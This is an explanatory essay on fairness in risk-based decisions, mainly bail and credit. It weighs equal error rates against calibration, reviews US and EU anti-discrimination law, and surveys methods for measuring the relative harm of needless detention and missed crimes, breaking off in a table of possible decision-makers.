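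To equalise the false positive rates, the court has to treat people with the same risk differently. It could raise group D's rate to 33% by jailing 20 of its members with a risk of 0.20, while releasing everyone in group C with that risk. Or it could lower group C's rate to 11% by releasing about 33 of its 50 members with a risk of 0.60, while jailing everyone in group D with that risk. If risk were measured on a finer scale, the court would set a lower threshold for group D or a higher one for group C.

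The court could equalise the rates without group-specific thresholds by detaining everybody, detaining nobody or ignoring the risk scores and holding a lottery, but these methods are useless. Better information is more promising because a model that separated people perfectly would produce no false positives in either group, although pretrial tools are very far from perfect.

Equal base rates would not guarantee equal error rates either. Suppose everyone in one group has a risk of 0.30, while half of another group has a risk of 0.10 and the other half 0.50. Both groups average 0.30, but a threshold of 0.40 detains nobody in the first group and half of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make this point with simulated data and conclude that detention rates and false positive rates are poor evidence of whether a decision-maker is using different thresholds.

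### What equal rates would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated how much public safety a court would give up to meet various definitions of fairness. They used data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County and built their own model, which excluded race, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. They assumed the court would detain 30% of defendants, which matches the share with a COMPAS score of 5 or more.

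With a single threshold, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black and 14% of white defendants. For each definition of fairness, the researchers then looked for the rule that met it and prevented the most violent crime while detaining the same number of people.

| Requirement | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
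|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If a court equalised false positive rates, 14 of every 100 people it detained would have been released under a single threshold. The court would release 14 riskier people in their place.

The 7% increase may be too high because the study measures crime by arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, releasing more Black defendants would lead to less additional crime than the study estimates. The estimate also covers two years, much longer than most pretrial detention. Any version of the estimate would still involve some trade-off, and someone has to decide whether more equal error rates are worth the additional crime. A court might also do more for both goals by detaining fewer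 people and supporting those it releases, an alternative the study mentions.

### Long's case against equal error rates

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long argues that fairness gives a court no reason to equalise false positive rates, and that the threshold should instead give proper weight to the harm of each error. His main example is a teacher who grades two classes of 30 papers. In one class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in the other the numbers are reversed. The teacher uses the same standards for both, and 80% of the Bs the teacher gives in each class are correct.

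| | Mostly A papers | Mostly B papers |
|---|---|---|
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Share of A papers that get a B | 10% | 40% |

A student in the second class who wrongly gets a B can complain about the mistake, but has no reason to wish they had been in the first class, where the same paper would have received the same grade. Long argues that if a difference between groups gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that it is unfair. A Black defendant with a COMPAS score of 8 would likewise have no reason to prefer being in the other group, if a white defendant with that score has the same chance of rearrest and gets the same treatment.

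Long also considers a programme that gives money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising its false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk got paid. Someone who wants equal false positive rates for bail because equal rates help a disadvantaged group would probably not want them here.

This argument doesn't require the same threshold for everyone. Long accepts group-specific thresholds if errors do more harm to one group, and sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. This would raise *K* in the formula *K/H* for Black defendants, and so raise their threshold. Long also accepts that a high false positive rate can do harm of its own. If many harmless people from one neighbourhood are already in jail, detaining another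 may do more damage there than elsewhere.

These concessions bring Long closer to ProPublica's supporters than their disagreement about error rates suggests. But race is a crude measure of how much detention hurts someone. Adjusting *K* for each defendant who has a job, children or a tenancy to lose would protect many of the same people, as well as white defendants in the same position.

Long's argument also depends on calibration to the right outcome. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of a new crime for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants. If a court detains everyone with an 8, those Black defendants face a 40% chance of needless detention and the white defendants a 20% chance. Scores that predict arrests equally well for both groups could still have this fault if policing is unequal. Long thinks COMPAS quite plausibly has this fault and that courts should correct it.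 But equalising the error rates would correct it by the right amount only by coincidence.

### What calibration misses

Calibrated scores and a single threshold can still hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants. In both races, 20% of defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses criminal records to divide Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. Every score is accurate on average, but the court detains the Black defendants with a risk of 40% and no white defendants.

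Long's position can account for this case because he treats calibration as necessary but not sufficient for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that it is even necessary. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for the same kind of job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee ignores sex and correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

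| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the committee judges qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Of these, actually qualified | 162 (84%) | 18 (27%) |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |

The committee's verdict of "qualified" is much less reliable for women, so it is not calibrated across the sexes. But it seems wrong to call the committee biased against men, since each man would have had the same result if he were a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen finds no good reason to judge courts and employers by different standards. He also turns Long's argument around, saying that an unqualified man has no reason to wish he were a woman, because his chance of being wrongly accepted would still be 10%. On this view, a lack of calibration caused by different base rates is not necessarily unfair.

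The example shows that it can be fair to ignore accurate information about a protected attribute. An employer who wanted the best predictions would demand stronger evidence from women, which looks like sex discrimination. But the example supports equalising error rates in bail less strongly. The committee has equal error rates because it ignores sex, whereas a court would have to take account of race and treat equally risky people differently to equalise them. Lippert-Rasmussen argues only that fairness could count in favour of doing this, and that crime prevention or political legitimacy might count for more. He does not recommend that judges do it.

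Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, defends almost the opposite view. Hinsch argues that the only formal requirement of a fair procedure is equal *predictive values*. This means that among people who get the same label, such as "likely to default", the label should be correct for the same share of people in every group.

The argument begins with what the decision-maker can know. A bank does not know which applicants would repay, so it cannot single them out and give them equal chances. An airline passenger may know he has no bomb, but security staff do not, and requiring them to act on what only he knows would be unreasonable. Hinsch also worries about "fairness shopping", in which companies that can choose between measures of fairness pick the one that suits their business.

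The outcome can still be unjust when predictive values are equal. Hinsch also asks whether the burden on each person is proportionate and whether the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is acceptable. For instance, if frequent house moves lower a credit rating, this may hurt someone on a low income far more than a well-paid professional.

Hinsch's test has its own problem when a threshold turns scores into decisions. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and the scores are accurate, but everyone above the threshold has a risk of 0.30 in one group and 0.60 in another. Then 70% of the first group's detainees would not have reoffended, compared with 40% of the second group's. Equalising these shares would again require group-specific thresholds. Hinsch allows for tolerable differences, but this one is large. It is better to check calibration at each level of risk and, separately, that nobody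 has left out useful information about one group.

### Risk in a world where race has no effect

*What Is Fairness?*, by Bothmann and colleagues, proposes changing the prediction instead of the threshold. The prediction would be based on a fictitious world in which protected attributes have no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. For example, if race affects where people live and how often the police stop them, it may also affect how many prior arrests they have. The model should then use the record each person would have had without those effects, because society may decide to take responsibility for them instead of leaving them with the individual.

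They illustrated the idea with the COMPAS data. They ranked each non-white defendant's number of prior offences among non-white defendants of the same age and sex, then replaced that number with the one at the same rank among comparable white defendants. They also adjusted the seriousness of the charge and the record of rearrest, then trained a new model on the adjusted data.

| Defendant | Prior offences | Prior offences after adjustment | Original predicted risk | New predicted risk |
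|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white man, 63 | 23 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Non-white man, 54 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| White woman, 50 | 30 | 30 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

On average, predictions for non-white defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points, though they rose for 24% of these defendants. Predictions for white defendants barely changed on average, but some, like the 50-year-old woman's, changed a great deal because prior offences had less influence in the new model.

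It is hard to say what this fictitious world should look like. The experiment used white defendants as the baseline, but Bothmann and colleagues consider a non-white baseline, or one in between, equally valid. The choice matters once a court applies a fixed threshold. A white baseline lowers the 63-year-old's risk to 0.30. A non-white baseline would leave his record unchanged and generally worsen white defendants' records, so the court would probably detain more people.

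The method also requires a diagram of what causes what. The experiment's diagram includes only race, age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and rearrest, and the researchers stress that a realistic one would be more complex. Two experts could draw different diagrams and reach different predictions for the same person. They couldn't settle the dispute by comparing the predictions with outcomes, because the outcomes in the fictitious world never happen.

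The adjusted figure may be nearer to the 63-year-old's actual chance of committing a crime if his original prediction was high because the police watched him more closely. But if it was high because disadvantage made him more likely to offend, future victims still face the higher risk, and *K/H* is a threshold for that actual risk. A society that accepts responsibility for the disadvantage can act on it in other ways, such as paying for housing or treatment, that do not require a court to use a figure it believes is too low.

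Adjusting one group's scores also treats people differently by group because, as Long points out, it is equivalent to changing that group's threshold. In the experiment, a white man and a non-white man of the same age with 23 prior offences would get different predictions because of their race.

### What American law allows

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, the unequal effects of a neutral rule. A race-specific threshold is disparate treatment even if it is meant to equalise error rates.

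For bail, the main limit is the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Any racial classification by the government must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and a race-specific detention threshold would be very unlikely to meet that standard. The test for classifications by sex is less strict. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected a due process challenge to the use of sex in COMPAS scores at sentencing.

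Courts give officials much more freedom to use neutral rules. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), unequal effects alone do not violate equal protection, so a challenger must show a discriminatory purpose. Courts would therefore probably uphold the charge-based rule that detained 30% of group A and 10% of group B, unless a challenger showed that officials chose it to detain more of group A.

For credit, the main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other attributes. A lender cannot accept a default risk of up to 14% from applicants of one race but only 10% from those of another. The Act exempts special programmes that help disadvantaged groups get credit, but a new rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) practically ends this exemption for profit-making lenders, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core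 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The bureau was concerned that programmes based on race or sex could violate equal protection.

The same rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removes liability for disparate impact from the regulation. Under the earlier version, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The lender that was stricter about small loans could have defended itself by pointing to its fixed costs. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the agency had never before taken the position that ECOA does not authorise such liability. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision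 and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The change may not last, because courts can disagree with an agency about what a statute means. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such case.

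Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact checks, because they can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A neutral rule with unequal effects could therefore be lawful for a $2,000 personal loan in one state but open to challenge for the same loan in another state, or for a mortgage in either.

The mortgage industry is challenging state rules too. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the industry's argument that the state is pushing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A lender can often reduce unequal effects without a race-specific threshold by changing a rule for everybody, for example by cutting the fixed cost of small loans, and this makes the conflict less serious. The lender needs data on race to find the problem,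 but not to decide on each application.

### What European law allows

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Its directives on race and sex cover services offered to the public, including credit. A lender that set a different threshold for women or an ethnic minority would be discriminating directly, and accurate statistics would not normally justify the difference. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums because their risks differed. The directives allow positive action to make up for disadvantage, but it is uncertain whether this would cover lending thresholds that differ by group.

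Leaving sex out of credit scores may disadvantage women. Hinsch notes that Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, does not use sex in its scores. Some evidence suggests that women are better credit risks than men, though the research is inconclusive. If they are, including sex would improve women's scores and make the predictions better calibrated.

Neutral rules with unequal effects are lawful in the EU if the lender can justify them. Germany's equal treatment law, which Hinsch quotes, requires a legitimate aim and means that are "appropriate and necessary". Covering the fixed cost of a small loan is a legitimate aim. But a stricter threshold may not be necessary, since the lender could perhaps charge a small fee or process the loan more cheaply.

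National law mainly governs bail in Europe, but the European Convention on Human Rights also binds every EU member state and forbids discrimination in the right to liberty. The European Court of Human Rights has held that no difference in treatment based decisively on ethnic origin can be justified, which would rule out different thresholds for different ethnic groups. It also recognises indirect discrimination, so a national court that detained 30% of one ethnic group and 10% of another under a rule based on the charge might have to justify the rule, even if nobody intended the difference.

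## Measuring how people weigh the two errors

Most of the bail thresholds calculated so far used invented values for harm, such as 20 for a detention and 100 for a crime. The law does not supply real figures. Stevenson and Mayson know of no statute or court decision that states how likely a crime must be, over what period, to justify detention. According to *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020), most justice systems also take no explicit position on which error is worse or by how much. One of its examples is a validation study of a youth risk tool in Hennepin County that never mentions false positives or false negatives. Anyone who wants a ratio between the two harms has to ask people or study what they have already decided.

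### A day in jail or a burglary

Economists often measure harms that have no market price by asking what people would pay to avoid them, a method called *contingent valuation*. The answers depend on wealth, since someone who earns $40,000 a year can offer much less than a billionaire to avoid the same burglary. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to imagine that they could be jailed or become victims of crime, and to compare those harms directly, without using money. They call this *relative harm valuation*.

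Stevenson describes the online survey in a podcast, the University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*. Respondents first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime. They then chose between, for example, spending a month in jail and being burgled. Anyone who chose the month in jail got a harder choice, such as a year in jail or the burglary. After a few choices, respondents said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the burglary. They answered the same questions about robbery and serious assault.

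*Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, by Stevenson and Mayson in The Appeal, reports that the median survey respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. Nearly a third of the sample said they or a loved one had been in jail or prison, and another third said they or a loved one had been the victim of a crime. The medians in both groups were almost the same as in the whole sample. They also varied little by race, gender or social class.

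These answers give a threshold. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, *K/H* for a month's detention is 1, so the court would have to be certain that the defendant would otherwise commit a serious assault that month. If two weeks in jail are half as bad as a month, *K/H* for two weeks is 0.5, and the court could detain someone with more than a 50% chance of committing a serious assault within those two weeks. The table gives thresholds for other cases, each expressed as the chance of the crime during the detention itself.

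| Length of detention | To prevent a burglary | To prevent a robbery | To prevent a serious assault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 33% | 3% |
| 3 days | Never | 100% | 10% |
| 2 weeks | Never | Never | About 50% |
| 1 month | Never | Never | 100% |

"Never" means that preventing one such crime could not justify the detention. To be justified, a month in jail would have to prevent about 30 burglaries or 10 robberies.

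The 3% in the top row is hard to reach because it is a risk of serious assault within a single day. The highest-risk COMPAS group described earlier has a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence over a whole month. By the median answer, jailing that group for a month would do 40 times as much harm as it prevented. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing risk tool can identify people who are dangerous enough to detain.

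This conclusion holds even if the medians are inexact. If respondents exaggerated the harm of jail tenfold, the threshold for a month's detention would still be 10%, four times the risk in the highest-risk group. Arrests also undercount offences, but if police made an arrest for only a quarter of violent offences, that group's true risk would be about 10%. Even with both errors, the group would only just reach the threshold.

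### What the survey leaves out

Stevenson and Mayson did not ask about murder, rape or domestic violence, because they didn't expect the method to work well for these crimes. Most people would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. A rare but terrible crime can still change the calculation. Suppose 1% of violent offences are murders, each as bad as 40 years in jail, and the rest are each as bad as a serious assault. The average violent offence is then as bad as almost six months in jail, and the threshold for a month's detention falls from 100% to about 17%. Murders would have to make up about 8% of violent offences to lower it to 2.5%. The conclusion about existing tools therefore holds, but a court with specific evidence that a defendant plans to kill someone could still justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson accept that the facts of a case may sometimes identify such a person.

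The two-week threshold is based on the assumption that every day in jail is equally bad. If the first few days cause most of the harm, for instance because the person loses their job, two weeks could be nearly as bad as a month, and the threshold would be much closer to 100%.

The median also hides disagreement. Suppose three people think a serious assault is as bad as 10, 30 and 320 days in jail. The median is 30 days, which gives a threshold of 100% for 30 days' detention. The average is 120 days, which gives 25%. But if the researchers average the harm of a day in jail, measured in assaults, the threshold is 136%, so the court should never detain. The median gives the same threshold in either unit, but it gives no extra weight to people with extreme views.

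Crime and jail also harm people other than the victim and the detainee. Yang's *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (2017) lists the main costs and benefits of pretrial detention that a policymaker might count, and finds gaps in the evidence on their size. Stevenson and Mayson expect the omitted harms to fall on both sides, since crime frightens a neighbourhood and jail separates people from their families. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the omitted harms cancel out.

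Respondents may also misjudge what jail or crime is like. It is reassuring that people with experience gave similar answers, although "experience" here includes a loved one's. Bambauer and Roth (2021) independently developed a similar survey to judge whether prison sentences are out of proportion to the harm of the crime. *Choosing Freedom*, an Inquest article they wrote with Stevenson and Mayson, reports that women in Bambauer and Roth's survey were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. Stevenson and Mayson found no such difference. The article also gives one day, not three, as the typical answer for robbery in Stevenson and Mayson's series of studies. If one day is right, the threshold for a day's detention to prevent a robbery would be 100% instead of 33%.

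An older survey found similar aversion to confinement. In *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, Mossman and Hart (1993) asked people to choose between three days of involuntary hospitalisation and an attack by someone with a knife. Most chose the hospital, but a substantial minority chose the attack. A single choice like this only bounds the ratio. For someone who prefers the attack, *K/H* is above 1, so even a certain knife attack would not justify three days of confinement. For someone who prefers the hospital, the threshold is below 100%, but it could be 90% or 5%.

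### Whether an accused person's welfare counts equally

Stevenson and Mayson asked people about themselves because Stevenson thought that, if asked how bad a month in jail would be for "George", people would assume George had done something bad and care less about his suffering. First-person questions avoid this prejudice, but they also leave out any considered view that an accused person's welfare should count for less than a victim's. The survey measures how bad jail is for the person inside. The claim that a court should give that harm full weight comes from the law against punishment before trial, not from the respondents.

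Someone who rejects that claim can still use the survey. If a court counts an accused person's suffering at half its value, the threshold for a month's detention to prevent a serious assault falls from 100% to 50%. To justify jailing the highest-risk COMPAS group, the court would have to count that suffering at about one fortieth of its value. Such a discount is very hard to defend for people who have not been convicted, and detaining anyone at lower risk would require an even bigger one.

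Stevenson and Mayson suspect that current practice already involves a discount. Judges and the public may see accused people as criminals who have forfeited their liberty, or expect time in jail to count towards a later sentence. Accused people are also disproportionately Black, brown and poor, while the public tends to imagine victims as white and wealthy. Even credible evidence that the accused person has threatened a particular victim doesn't always call for a discount, because the evidence also raises *p*, which is often enough to let a court protect the victim.

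A Finnish survey suggests that people can tolerate a high rate of errors that fall mostly on others. For *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), Wernick, Medlar and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults about software that checks passenger records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. They estimated that respondents would accept a false positive rate of 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel. In the EU, a rate of 0.1% would produce about 500,000 false positives a year, and a rate of 14.7% would produce more than 70 million.

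Wernick and colleagues ask whether people can take proper account of harms to others. Their survey doesn't isolate that problem, because extra airport checks are much less harmful than jail, and Finns have unusually high trust in the police. It does show that asking about rates is dangerous, because someone may find 15% acceptable without realising how many people that is.

### Asking officials for a ratio

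Before fitting a model, the statistician Richard Berk, who builds forecasting models for criminal justice agencies, asks officials how much worse one error is than the other. This ratio compares only the two errors, so it fits the formula *K/(K+H)*. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department chose a ratio of 10 to 1 for a model that forecast murder and attempted murder by people on probation or parole, with a missed murder as the worse error. That gives a threshold of 1/(10 + 1), or 9.1%.

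Other projects have used very different ratios. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020), missing a violent offender counts as 8 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 11.1%. For missed hearings, *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative, which gives a threshold of 66.7%. That ratio was only an illustration, though it broadly matched what the people involved preferred. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), officials responsible for arraignments (a defendant's first court hearing) provisionally treated all errors as equally bad and left the final ratio for later, though a provisional ratio could become permanent if nobody revisits it.

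Even a carefully chosen ratio can be misapplied in the model. Berk and colleagues concluded that the Philadelphia model had applied the 10-to-1 ratio because it made about ten false positives for every false negative. In *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, Seed (2009) objects that such a ratio applies to each decision and does not fix the total number of errors. In the earlier group of 100 defendants, a new crime was 5 times as bad as a needless detention, and the best rule made 39 false positives and 4 false negatives, a ratio of almost 10 to 1. A court that adjusted the threshold until there were 5 false positives for every false negative would have released people it should have detained.

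The mistake mattered in Philadelphia. In a test on 33,190 people, the model missed 198 of the 348 who went on to kill or try to kill someone, and wrongly flagged 2,193 others. Under the department's own ratio, which weights a missed case as 10 and a false alarm as 1, the model's errors have a weighted total of 4,173. This is worse than flagging nobody, which would have missed all 348 cases for a total of 3,480.

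Seed thought that 10 to 1 might be too low, and did not recommend flagging nobody. At about 15 to 1 the model's benefits would equal its harms, and at 100 to 1 it would cut the total weighted harm by more than a third. The department's ratio treated a murder as 10 times as bad as holding someone in prison unnecessarily, but five years in prison is much worse than a week. Officials can't give a meaningful ratio without knowing how long the detention would last.

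People who choose a ratio should also see the predictions it produces. With the ratio of 8 to 1, the model in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* predicted that 28% of white offenders would be arrested for a violent crime after release, and about 85% of these predictions were wrong. That may be acceptable for a programme that offers counselling, but officials who planned to use the predictions for detention might want to reconsider the ratio.

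### Asking judges for a threshold

In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, Monahan and Silver (2003) asked 26 judges for the threshold itself rather than the ratio. The judges saw five risk classes from an earlier study of violence among psychiatric patients and said at which class they would order short-term civil commitment (involuntary hospitalisation) for someone who was a danger to others. As a group they chose the third class, in which the likelihood of a violent act was 26%, but individual judges differed greatly.

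Under *K/H*, a threshold of 26% means that a violent act counts as about 3.8 times as bad as a short commitment, or about 2.8 times as bad under *K/(K+H)*. The 26% figure is approximate because judges had only five options, so a judge whose real threshold was 20% could not choose it. It also does not transfer directly to bail, because a judge may think that hospital treatment helps the patient, which would lower *K*, but few judges would say the same of jail.

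The disagreement among judges may be the more important finding, because better predictions will not make their decisions consistent if they set different thresholds even when they have the same risk estimates.

### Choosing between two sets of results

Many people find it hard to say exactly how many times worse one error is than another, but they can say which of two outcomes they prefer. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method for finding the ratio from such choices.

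Among the 100 defendants, detaining everyone above 0.15 produces 39 false positives and 4 false negatives, while detaining everyone above 0.30 produces 15 and 10. Someone who prefers the result at 0.30 would accept 6 more new crimes to avoid 24 needless detentions, so they consider a new crime less than 4 times as bad as a needless detention. Detaining everyone above 0.50 produces 3 false positives and 18 false negatives. If the same person still prefers the result at 0.30, they would accept 12 more needless detentions to prevent 8 new crimes, so they consider a new crime more than 1.5 times as bad. These two limits put their threshold between 0.20 and 0.40.

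The full method starts with thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 and compares the results of neighbouring pairs. The answers rule out half of the range, and the process repeats within the other half. Five rounds narrow the threshold to a range of about 3 percentage points. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the method tolerates some inconsistent answers. However, it assumes that each additional error of the same kind is equally bad, which is not true for someone who would never accept more than ten new crimes, whatever the number of detentions.

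*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test with real users. Ten people compared pairs of models for diagnosing breast cancer, using charts that showed how many patients out of 100 would get each kind of result.

| Participants | Threshold from their choices | A missed cancer compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | About 31 times as bad |
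| 6 | 12.5–14% | 6–7 times as bad |
| 2 | 33–36% | About twice as bad |

All ten participants knew which error they thought was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing the charts was easier. Each then judged 15 more pairs, and for nine of the ten, the ratio from their earlier choices predicted at least 87% of the new ones. This is promising, but the study didn't compare the method with a simpler one, and some of the pairs may have been easy to predict.

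Participants also wanted to know more about the consequences of each error, such as the expense and distress it causes. Without that information, one person might have imagined a false alarm as an extra scan and another as months of treatment, so part of the difference between 2 and 31 may come from different assumptions about the facts. In a bail version, the charts would need to show how long each detention lasts and which crimes the released defendants commit.

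### Inferring values from past decisions

A court could instead work out the ratio from judges' past decisions, as in the earlier example where filling 30 jail places implied a *K/H* between 0.20 and 0.40. This avoids hypothetical questions because the judges' decisions were real. But if the court then sets its threshold in that range, the new rule will detain the same 30 people. The rule may make decisions more consistent, but it cannot show that 30 was the right number to detain.

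The inferred ratio also reflects much besides the harms of jail and crime. As Stevenson points out in the podcast, a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face hostile news coverage or even lose the job. But nobody finds out which detainees would have stayed out of trouble. Past decisions therefore partly reflect how each error affects the judge, as well as the size of the jail and any tendency to care less about poor or Black defendants. A rule based on those decisions would preserve these influences while appearing to rest on data.

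Mistaken beliefs about risk also distort these measurements. Suppose a judge wants to detain people with a risk above 0.30 but overestimates everyone's risk threefold, and so detains people whose real risk is just over 0.10. A researcher who assumes that the judge knew the real risks will conclude that the judge considers a crime 10 times as bad as detention, when the judge's actual ratio is about 3.3.

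In Kentucky, judges became more lenient after the state started recommending against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A researcher who inferred from their decisions how they weigh the two errors would get different answers before and after the recommendation, though nothing suggests that it made jail more harmful or crime less harmful.

Stated preferences have the opposite weakness, because nothing happens to respondents as a result of their answers and they may never have thought about the question before. But their answers don't depend on how many people courts already detain, so they can be evidence against current practice. A court that jails the highest-risk COMPAS group for a month acts on a ratio at least 40 times the survey's median. Averaging the two figures would make little sense, because the gap needs an explanation.

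### What people say about credit

There is much less evidence for lending. The closest recent study, *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each participant considered one of four decisions: prison sentencing, mortgage interest rates, hiring or medical insurance. In the prison scenario, 46% found it acceptable for a person to assess the risk, compared with 33% for an automated system. In the mortgage scenario, the figures were 73% and 46%.

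Participants then chose between competing aims for an automated system. "Privacy" here means preventing an employee from finding out whether a particular person's data was used to train the system, and "security" means preventing someone from manipulating its results.

| Choice | Prison sentencing | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or fairness | 80% chose accuracy | 75% chose accuracy |
| Privacy or fairness | 63% chose fairness | 60% chose privacy |
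| Security or fairness | 60% chose security | 67% chose security |

Three things weaken the evidence that people prefer accuracy. The fairest option came with "highly incorrect" results, so some people may have chosen accuracy to avoid a useless system. In the hiring scenario, the biased system favoured brunettes, and bias by hair colour does not have the history that racial discrimination has. Many participants also regarded an unfair result as an inaccurate one. Bosri and colleagues also found that members of minority groups were less accepting of automation in the prison scenario than other participants.

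The study does not provide a cost ratio for either bail or credit, because "accuracy" treats both kinds of error alike. A model that wrongly refuses 100 good borrowers can be as accurate as one that approves 100 people who default. Participants who chose accuracy did not say which of these models they would prefer.

A lender's accounts show its own costs, but not how much a borrower gains from a loan or is harmed by a default. Past lending decisions don't reveal these amounts either, because lenders mostly aim for profit. Applying for a loan suggests that a person expects to benefit, but some applicants underestimate their risk of default.

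To adapt the choice between jail and crime to credit, researchers could ask people whether they would rather miss out on a $10,000 loan they could have repaid, or get the loan and default after a year. A person who thinks the default is 4 times as bad should want the lender to refuse them when their risk of default is above 20%. Researchers would have to specify what the money is for and what happens after a default, because someone who imagines losing a home will answer differently from someone who imagines a few unpleasant phone calls.

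## Who should set the rule

Surveys, officials' ratios and past decisions give very different values for the harm of a needless detention. Better data could narrow some of these gaps, for example by showing how many people lose a job after a month in jail. But a court can't determine from data how many months in jail it should accept to prevent one assault. Somebody has to make that judgment, and people would disagree about it.

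### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because of this danger, scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

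Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should only assign probabilities. Suppose tests show that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating monkeys but not children. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, but the harm from being wrong about it depends on what someone does with the vaccine.

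Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that scientists who report a probability of 0.9 have accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Rudner's supporters have failed to refute either Jeffrey or the philosopher Isaac Levi, who objected that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act.

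This dispute makes little difference to whether a threshold involves a value judgement. A court that applies a threshold is acting, because it jails or releases someone, and Jeffrey agrees that the costs of error matter to actions. The disagreement is about the predicted risk: if Jeffrey is right, statisticians could estimate *p* without making ethical judgements, and someone else could choose *K* and *H*.

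That division of labour is useful but hard to achieve completely. Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that designing a risk tool requires trade-offs that reflect values. Sterkenburg (2025) finds some arguments for this conclusion hasty in *Values in machine learning*, but agrees that value judgements enter in practice. In an earlier example, a court released only 60 of 100 defendants with the same score, so the group's rearrest rate could have been anywhere from 12% to 52%. A statistician who has to report one number must make an assumption about the other 40, and a pessimistic assumption could put more people in jail. Reporting the whole range would leave more of that choice to whoever sets the threshold.

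### Seven possible decision-makers

| Who decides | What they know | Whom they answer to | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | How often the model is wrong, and for whom | Clients and funders | They build in defaults that nobody else examines |
| Expert panels | Research on outcomes and treatments | Professional bodies or public agencies | They keep a conventional figure after the reasons for it have weakened |
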